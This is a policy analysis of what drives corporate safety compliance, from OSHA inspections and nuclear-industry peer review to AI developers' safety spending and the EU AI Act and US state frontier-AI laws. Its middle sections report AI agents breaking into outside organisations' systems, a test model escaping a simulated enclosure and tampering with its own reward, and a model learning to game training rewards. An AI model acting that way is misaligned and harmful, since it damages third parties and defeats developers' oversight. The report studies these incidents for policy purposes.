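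Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promises without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep theirs.

Close inspection helped while explicit threats didn't, possibly because a company under threat can make a promise just to get the regulator to go away. Regular inspections come after the promise, when the company has to decide whether to pay for the work. They also give managers who believe in the programme an argument for funding it, as Waldman's privacy officers hoped clearer legal duties would.

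Facilities chose whether to promise, and regulators chose which ones to monitor, so some of the difference may come from differences between the facilities themselves. Still, the importance of inspection fits the randomised evidence from California, where Toffel and his colleagues found fewer injuries at inspected workplaces. The result about poor compliers is a warning for lawmakers who want to use voluntary commitments to reform the least careful companies, because those companies are the least likely to keep their promises without inspection.

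An equivalent inspection of an AI developer would require someone with enough access to compare its published framework with what its staff actually do. Amodei's proposal to put outside evaluators inside every leading developer would provide that access, as long as the company couldn't limit what they saw.

### When the neighbours read about it

In May 2009 OSHA's national office told its regional offices to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to a large fine. The cutoff was $40,000 in some regions and $45,000 in others. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this rule to measure how publicity about one company affects others.

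A plant fined $41,000 has probably committed much the same violations as one fined $39,000, but normally only the first would appear in a press release. Johnson compared what happened at other facilities near plants fined just above and just below the cutoffs for a press release. He explains in a 2017 draft that OSHA had not announced the cutoffs, so companies could hardly have negotiated their fines to stay just below them.

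After a press release about OSHA violations at one facility, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other facilities in the same industry within about three miles, according to *One press release OSHA violations yields compliance equal 210 inspections*, from Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. The effect was smaller farther away but extended to 31 miles. Workers at these facilities also suffered fewer injuries, so it is unlikely that the companies had improved only their records.

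Earlier research found that a typical inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at later inspections of the same facility. Publicity about a neighbour therefore seems to have improved compliance about 50% more than a direct visit would have. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. He told Safety+Health (*Regulation by Shaming*, 2020) that this number depends on some assumptions. It also rests on about 311 inspections of facilities in the same industry within 31 miles, so it would be lower for an industry with fewer facilities nearby.

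*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that after OSHA issued press releases about safety violations, facilities improved substantially in areas with strong unions but not at all where unions were weak. The most likely explanation is that workers used the publicity to demand safer conditions, and that unions made those demands harder to refuse. Customers can also put pressure on companies. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised violations there.

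Most AI researchers don't belong to unions, but the best of them can easily move to a rival. Publicity about a failed evaluation might therefore influence a developer that competes for those people. It would have less effect on a developer whose staff and customers didn't care. Publicity also requires someone outside the company to discover the failure, as OSHA's inspectors did with the violations that the agency reported to newspapers.

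### Rivals who can punish each other

A company's competitors often understand its technology better than the government does, and they may suffer if it causes a disaster, so companies have some reason to police one another. But each company would also like the others to do the expensive work while it benefits from the industry's better reputation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes this free riding as one of the main obstacles to self-regulation.

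The American chemical industry's trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, when the public distrusted the industry after Bhopal and other accidents. Members had to adopt codes on matters such as pollution prevention and emergency planning. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that the public and government consider unsafe or untrustworthy, since a code that is too demanding can drive members away.

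*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared chemical companies inside and outside the programme. On average, members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other companies. Later research also found no improvement attributable to membership. In several versions of the analysis, participating plants' air pollution, adjusted for toxicity and output, rose by 7% to 9% relative to other plants.

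The programme didn't require outside checks at the time, and members faced no clear punishment for ignoring the codes. A careless company could join, advertise its membership and change very little. King and Lenox conclude that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The association's representative replied in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new security programme would include third-party verification.

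American nuclear power companies had a stronger reason to watch one another. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they feared that another accident anywhere could close all their reactors. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company operating a nuclear power station joined it. Joseph Rees describes its history in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

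INPO sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to inspect each plant, usually about every two years, and grades what they find. It keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the chief executives of the other companies, who can put pressure on a colleague whose plant does badly. The industry's own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes every reactor operator contribute to compensation if the damage from an accident at any one of them exceeds that operator's insurance, so a company can lose money because of another's carelessness.

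The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs INPO with its power to shut down reactors. INPO had criticised the way the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was run for years, but the owner did not fix the problems. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that management was at fault, and the top executives left. Peer pressure had not been enough until the government acted, but INPO's knowledge of the plant helped turn the shutdown into a change of management.

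Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer during the 1980s, which suggests that operators were running them better. Not all of this improvement can be attributed to INPO, because the commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The nuclear and chemical industries are also hard to compare. A nuclear company runs a few similar plants, while chemical companies make thousands of different products, and a leak at one chemical factory does not threaten to close all the others.

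AI developers might act more like the nuclear companies if they believed that one company's disaster would lead governments to restrict them all. A few companies build the most capable models, and they have enough expertise to inspect each other. But they compete much more directly than regional electricity companies did in the 1980s, so they would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model. They also have no mutual insurer and no regulator with the nuclear commission's powers.

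### A regulator that depends on the company's engineers

Inspections and penalties are of little use if the regulator doesn't understand what it is inspecting. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so American law lets it authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve some of the work on the agency's behalf. Boeing's employees did much of the approval work for the 737 MAX.

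The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. During development, Boeing roughly quadrupled how far the software could move the tail's horizontal stabiliser, and key FAA staff didn't know how much more powerful it had become.

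In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated the MCAS software on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities later concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

Boeing's engineers had done real safety work on the aircraft, but the people checking that work had reasons to avoid delaying it. In a 2016 internal survey that a congressional committee obtained, 39% of responding Boeing employees who were authorised to act for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, which led the agency to leave the software out of its report on pilot training.

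The crashes cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, far more than using both sensors would have. The company therefore had a strong financial reason to prevent them, but a possible loss can influence a decision only if the people making it recognise the danger. An FAA engineer who understood the revised software might have asked what would happen if one sensor failed.

The problem was that the FAA could no longer judge some of the work it had delegated. Delegation itself was not new, and American airliners had become extremely safe under it. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the employees whom manufacturers choose to do this work, and prohibited the companies from interfering with them. That makes the employees more independent, but the FAA still needs its own engineers who can recognise a weak analysis.

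An AI regulator would start with a similar problem. Developers employ most of the people who know how to evaluate the most capable models, and pay them more than governments do. A law could require hundreds of pages of evaluation results and still leave nobody in government able to notice a missing test.

### The conditions compared

The table rates the evidence for each condition by how well it separates the condition's effect from other explanations. None of the evidence comes from AI companies.

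| Condition | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The expected penalty exceeds the cost saved by not complying | Managers respond to likelier and larger fines, but many firms comply when penalties are tiny | Moderate that penalties matter; weak that they must exceed the saving |
| Fines are large | Fan and colleagues found fewer later violations where penalties were stringent; Watson measured jobs and closures, not safety | Weak |
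| Inspectors keep checking | Random inspections reduced injuries; Short and Toffel found that closely watched facilities kept more of their promises | Strong for inspections; moderate for promises |
| The public learns about violations | Johnson found 73% fewer violations at nearby facilities, with no improvement where unions were weak | Strong, but only where somebody can act on the news |
| The company values its reputation or feels a duty to comply | Surveys and interviews by Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan | Moderate for large, well-known firms; weak for small ones |
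| Peers can punish a careless company | Responsible Care failed without sanctions; INPO had insurance and a powerful regulator behind it | Moderate that codes without sanctions fail; weak that INPO's methods would work elsewhere |
| The regulator can judge the work itself | The Boeing 737 MAX | Weak as a general rule, though investigators documented the case in detail |

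## What AI companies spend on safety and what has moved it

The leading AI developers disclose little about what they spend on safety. Outsiders have one company's estimate for a single week, a count of staff taken from public job profiles, an estimate of what one kind of monitoring costs, and an executive's remark.

### The few figures there are

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. It published the analysis on 17 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research by AI systems used about 12% in the same week, and the two shares may overlap because AI systems can do safety research. The 6% excludes the computing power used to serve customers, including the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic also didn't know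 that week that its models had broken into other organisations' computers, so the figure predates most of the changes it made that summer.

Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, counted 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in early 2026, about 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. A Bloomberg columnist, whose article Mint republished, had asked for the count after the companies declined to give their own numbers. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It tried to be generous by including temporary fellows and people with vague job titles, but it could easily have missed researchers whose profiles don't mention safety.

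OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low but again gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that far more people work on reducing AI risks than the 119 attributed to it. That is plausible, because an engineer who stops a model from cheating on its tasks may not have "safety" in her job title. But outsiders can't judge the objection without the companies' numbers.

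In August, OpenAI expanded the system that monitors its most capable models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft and other dangerous behaviour. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company did not say how much of its total computing power it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

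In September, Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, reportedly said that 5% to 10% of computing power had moved from training new models to safety work. This isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 6%, which is a total share rather than a change. A company that moved 5% could end up devoting 6% or 30% to safety, depending on where it started.

The base of each percentage matters a lot. For example, a hypothetical company has 100 units of computing power and uses 50 for research and development, including 40 for training new models. It also monitors models that use 15 units.

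| Published figure | What it is a share of | Units at the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 6% | Computing power for research and development | 3 |
| OpenAI's 20% | Computing power of the models it monitors | 3 |
| Chen's 5% to 10% | Computing power for training new models | 2 to 4 |

Very different percentages could therefore describe much the same effort. If Chen meant a share of all OpenAI's computing power, his figure would be 5 to 10 units instead. The staff count can't go in the table, because one safety researcher may use thousands of chips and another hardly any. Any trend in these figures over time would mostly reflect changes in company and definition.

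These figures probably leave out some safety costs. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing signs that it was learning to game its rewards (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The company had already used that computing power for ordinary training. Income lost by releasing a model later would not show up as safety spending either.

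### Anthropic's changes in the spring

In early April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also took some researchers off training new models and paused work on most new product features. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-funded thieves. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

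More people moved than Glass.ai had counted in Anthropic's entire safety staff, so a count in May could have been very different from one in March. But not all of this work fits the definition of safety investment. Reliability engineers may only keep a service running, and a company has a strong commercial reason to stop thieves from copying its most valuable model. In the spending model, Anthropic would bear a large share of the harm from a theft, so it would pay for much of this protection without any rule.

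Another change that month dealt more directly with how models behave. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for completing practice tasks. Some tasks accidentally reward cheating, for example by accepting code that fools the test instead of solving the problem. Anthropic was adding tasks faster than it could check them, so it froze changes for about a month while it rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for various faults and put them back only after fixing them.

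Anthropic trained a model on 80 real faulty tasks that allowed cheating, to find out what effect such tasks could have. It then tested the model in simulated cyber-security exercises, where another AI model made up the responses of the computers under attack. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated enclosure and attack other companies' simulated systems. It also tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cyber-security exercises.

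This is some evidence that checking training tasks makes a product safer and doesn't just produce records. However, the experiment compared the public models with a model trained on tasks chosen because they allowed cheating, not with one trained on the ordinary mixture Anthropic used before the freeze, so it can't show how much the spring's work improved the public models. Anthropic also admits that staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms.

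### The incidents and the pauses

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research systems. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

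OpenAI made further changes on 7 August, after early tests of an unreleased model called Astra. Under its own safety policy, OpenAI rates a model's cyber risk as "Critical", the highest level, if the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and put stricter controls on the model's use inside the company. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. OpenAI says that securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays", but gives no amount.

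Other companies found similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists later disclosures by Meta and Google. Google's model had entered three companies' systems in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

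In August, Anthropic was arguing that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down. By the end of the month, it reported that it had paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and, for a shorter time, its own evaluations. It had also suspended some of its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. Before restarting the evaluations, it moved high-risk tests to better-isolated computers and built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape. It also asked outside testers to check their own isolation before each evaluation and to watch the model while it ran.

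Evaluations are a form of safety investment, so pausing one temporarily reduces that investment. OpenAI had a related problem when its new restrictions stopped some safety research on Astra along with everything else, so it gave safety projects priority in moving to the more secure systems.

### Where the computing power went

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the company's use of computing power changed when it restricted Astra. In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

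OpenAI doesn't publish the amounts, but the proportions can be calculated from the percentages. If Astra-class models had 100 units before the restrictions, they lost 59 and the other models gained about 50. That gain was a 17.2% increase, so the other models must have started with about 293 units.

| | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
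| Total | 393 | 384 |

Astra's share of computing power fell from about a quarter to about a ninth, while the total fell by only 2%. OpenAI thinks researchers used the computing power they could no longer spend on Astra for other work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* uses this to argue that voluntary restraint has limits, since the computing power moved elsewhere even inside a company that wanted the restriction to work.

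The restriction may still have reduced risk, because Astra was the model OpenAI was worried about, and an experiment on a weaker model is less likely to lead to a serious cyber attack. But pausing experiments is different from investing more in safety, and the figures don't show how much of the moved computing power went to safety research. They also cover only one week and one kind of work. Just before that, from 20 July to 6 August, more than half of the computing power for Astra's reinforcement-learning experiments had gone to runs meant to test safety and security improvements.

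### The announcement of 30 November

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January and move more staff to safety work. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees, including some senior team leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to these areas, and most of them had worked on training or running models.

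The transfer seems large next to Glass.ai's count of 119, though Anthropic rejects that count. Much of the work again concerned security. Anthropic built restricted computing clusters to protect its models and technical secrets, and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That total doesn't measure how serious the issues were, and fixing one that let an attacker steal a model could matter more than fixing thousands of minor ones.

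Amodei said the delay wasn't a response to a particular incident and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The summer's incidents could still have influenced the standard it chose.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

No law is known to have ordered any of these pauses or transfers, but states had begun requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. Congress was considering stricter requirements, and companies can respond to a law before it passes, as the scrubber inventors of the 1980s apparently did. At the end of September, Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

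Both companies also had to consider investors. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its first public sale of shares until 2027, citing safety concerns. Anthropic went ahead with its sale on 19 November and raised $81 billion, 11 days before it announced its delay. A share sale could make a company more or less willing to delay a model, because investors may dislike both slower releases and owning part of a company whose models break into other people's computers.

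*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) argues that the pressure for speed is much stronger. Companies need better models to justify their valuations and to keep customers from switching to cheaper alternatives. Employees sometimes press for more caution. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Lawmakers in both parties responded.

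Anthropic transferred engineers in April, so the July break-ins can't have caused that move. OpenAI shut down its training service after finding that agents had compromised its systems, which explains the shutdown much better than a bill in Congress does. By November, the incidents, investigations, draft laws and investors were all possible influences on Anthropic, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

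### Promises that gave way

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept the promise, citing people familiar with the team's work. Five of them said the team had more trouble getting computing power after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved the team.

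The promise was hard to enforce, though it looked precise. OpenAI published no accounts that outsiders could use to check it, and no regulator or court was responsible for doing so. The promised amount was also based on the company's computing power in 2023. If that power had grown tenfold, the amount would have equalled only 2% of the new total, so OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving the team a shrinking share.

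Anthropic's safety policy had made a different kind of promise, to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards weren't adequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version dropped this commitment, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This follows the logic of the two rivals in the earlier example. A pause might also do the public little good if a less careful company took the lead.

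Anthropic's new policy relies partly on a published roadmap, which the company describes as a way to set public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. It says many of these goals need work across the whole company. The goals can influence where the company puts money and staff, but missing one does not force it to stop.

A company can break or abandon a safety promise without cutting its safety spending. Anthropic's two known staff transfers in 2026 both came after it dropped its commitment to pause, and it delayed training in November without that commitment in force. OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 may use more computing power than the 2023 team ever received. The promises failed as guarantees because the companies could change them when keeping them became expensive.

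### What each side infers

People who doubt that mandates are necessary can point to how much companies did without one. They acted quickly and worked on faults that a legislator would have struggled to specify, such as training tasks that reward cheating. Supporters of liability can argue that when a model breaks into a company's computers, the victim may be able to identify the developer, and the damage may be small enough for the developer to pay. Shavell's analysis suggests that the threat of a lawsuit works best in these conditions, though none of the companies has said that it moved staff because of that threat.

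Supporters of mandates reply that many of the changes came only after models had attacked outsiders, and that companies can reverse them as easily as they made them. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's August effort looked genuine, but said its strength and duration would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants governments to require the kind of safety commitments companies have made voluntarily.

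The July incidents at Anthropic complicate both views. Anthropic had spent the spring improving its defences but says it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It had switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards for the test and relied only on an outside tester's block on internet access to contain them, but the tester had accidentally left a route open. Voluntary effort had missed a serious danger, but a law that only required more outside testing would have created more chances for the same mistake, unless it also required the testers to contain the models properly.

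## What AI safety laws require and what they have changed

Four laws in Europe and the United States set safety duties for the companies that build the most capable AI models. The European Union's AI Act requires these companies to test their models and reduce the risks they find. The laws of California, New York and Illinois instead require each company to write, publish and follow its own safety rules.

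### The European duties

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that they could do harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the developers' duties. They have to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which people look for weaknesses and ways to misuse it. They also have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These duties apply even if anyone can download the model.

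The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. In July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice, written by independent experts, that gives more detail. Signing is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a developer writes a framework for managing the risks and sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. The developer must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one with an established safety record or the developer can't find anyone qualified. It must also give the people who test the model enough time, staff and computing power, which is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring investment in safety.

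Each developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and may go ahead only if the model stays within that limit. A company with a high tolerance for risk could therefore comply while releasing a model that a more cautious company would hold back.

These duties began to apply to new models in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or take it off the market.

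It is less clear whether the Act covers accidents during testing, such as the break-ins of July 2026. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the EU won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model escapes and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Act works rather like liability for these accidents. A company is held responsible for poor containment only after the containment fails, but the possibility of a fine still gives it a reason to take care.

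### The state laws

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft.

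When the company releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Frontier developers with less revenue only have to publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents.

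The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of California's requirements. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten matters and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system and may add reporting requirements.

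Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). From 2028, the act requires an annual independent audit, which has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since the leading developers operate in all of them.

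In the table, "own framework" means that the law requires the work only as far as the company's framework commits it to.

| Duty | Kind | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a safety framework and follow it | Management-based | Under the code | Yes | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| Assess and reduce severe risks | Management-based | Yes | Own framework | Own framework | Own framework |
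| Protect the model from theft | Management-based | Yes | Own framework | Own framework | Own framework |
| Test the model for dangerous abilities | Evaluation | Yes | Own framework | Own framework | Own framework |
| Report on risk assessments at release | Disclosure | To the AI Office, under the code | To the public | To the public, from 2027 | To the public, from 2027 |
| Report serious incidents to officials | Disclosure | Yes | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours, from 2027 | Within 72 hours, from 2027 |
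| Hire an independent auditor every year | Audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |

The state laws define incidents narrowly. A loss of control, for example, counts only if it kills or injures someone. The broader category of catastrophic harm requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, its developer would probably have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Most of the summer's break-ins might therefore not have qualified.

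### Doing safety work and describing it

None of the state laws sets a minimum number of tests or a maximum level of risk. A developer that commits in its framework to testing every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons must run those tests, but one that commits only to considering such tests might comply by holding a meeting. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

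The laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban would apply to a company that claimed to have run tests it never ran, but not to one that honestly described a minimal safety programme.

The Illinois audit will make it harder for a developer to write a good framework and then ignore it. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor's staff to read them on site and may limit their note-taking. The auditor must describe any material departures from the law's requirements in the final report.

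But the audit covers compliance with the law and the company's own framework, so a developer with a dangerous model could pass if its framework demands little. The audit report must also assess the company's "internal controls", a term the law doesn't define (DLA Piper, 2026). Edelman's research on discrimination law suggests that if the legislature doesn't define it, the companies' own lawyers and compliance staff will. The developer also decides, within limits, which passages of the report to redact, and the law gives state officials a right only to the redacted version.

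A bill introduced in the New York State Senate in May 2026 would go further on both points. Outside verifiers would check whether the redactions were justified, and officials could inspect the full report. From 2029, the verifiers would need state accreditation. A second bill, introduced there the same day, would set minimum standards for what companies promise in their frameworks.

A draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law has no such requirement. A later analysis by the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and kept assessments of internal use from the public.

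New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that takes effect in 2027 has no such ban. It also omits the audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

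### What the penalties can achieve

Illinois has the same maximum penalties as New York, and California allows up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. In the spending model, a company saved about $130 million by substituting paperwork for real safety work. Even if the state were certain to discover the substitution, fines of $1 million per violation would change the company's decision only if the state could prove more than 130 separate violations.

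The maximum European fine might outweigh what a company would save by not complying. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum of 3% is $1.5 billion. A one-in-ten chance of paying it would make the expected penalty $150 million, slightly more than the company would save. However, the Commission may impose much less. Large and closely watched companies may also fear a public lawsuit more than a state's fine.

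Employees could make violations easier to discover. California and Illinois protect safety staff who report serious dangers or breaches of the law, and require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Staff who use it get monthly updates on the company's response. According to Wilson Sonsini, employees in California can also sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees.

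All three state laws leave companies' other legal duties in place, so complying with them gives no automatic protection from a lawsuit over harm. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would instead free a developer from liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A company that published both could then lose much of its reason to invest in safety.

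### What has changed so far

The California and New York laws both contain a finding that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" published frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. The laws' main requirement, to publish a framework, therefore mostly made existing practice mandatory for the leading companies. The laws also gave these companies a new duty to follow their frameworks, with a penalty for failing to.

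Rules about when developers must publish safety information may also change their behaviour. In March 2025 Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. California now requires large developers to publish their summaries by the time they release a model.

Some documents do exist because of the law. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. Writing it was compliance spending, but the framework doesn't show that Anthropic did any additional safety work. A company with two documents can also put its more ambitious promises in the one the law doesn't enforce.

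In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. Because of SB 53, outsiders could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law and not only a voluntary promise. But the dispute was about which safeguards OpenAI had promised, and these may differ from the ones the model needed.

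The European Commission acted sooner after gaining its powers. On 29 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

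Press reports sometimes combine the two. Arab 48 reports that more than 30 companies were answering questions about safety and security, which would make the safety inquiry much broader than in Mondaq's account. If Mondaq is right, the larger number is mainly evidence about disclosure. Many companies seem to have ignored a disclosure duty during the year when nobody could fine them for it, although those with models on the market before August 2025 have extra time to comply.

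The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes the requests as a step that can come before an investigation, although Punto Informatico calls this an investigation. The requests don't establish that either company broke the law. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies.

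Both companies tightened their controls in August, the month the Commission gained its powers. But the break-ins had already given them a strong reason to, so the timing doesn't show whether the new powers made any difference.

Independent ratings provide a little more evidence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, had experts grade companies' safety practices in July and December 2025. Anthropic received a C+ both times. OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C, while xAI and Meta stayed at D. These small improvements could have many causes. California passed its law between the two reports, but the law didn't take effect until January 2026. The institute also changed some of its criteria.

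Comparing companies' reports from before and after a disclosure law could be misleading, because the law makes companies publish what they do, and a longer list of evaluations could describe work they were already doing in private. To find out whether the law increased investment, researchers would need internal records of when each evaluation began and how many people worked on it. They could also compare companies just above and below the $500 million threshold, but so few companies are near it that one company's unusual year could decide the result.

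### What compliance costs

The best-known official estimate of the AI Act's compliance costs covers high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. In 2021 the Commission estimated that a typical high-risk system costing €170,000 would need €6,000 to €7,000 of work to meet the requirements, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or about 5% to 9% of the system's price in total. The estimate doesn't cover the duties for general-purpose models, which the EU added to the Act later. Testing one of those models for dangerous abilities is very different from documenting a recruitment tool.

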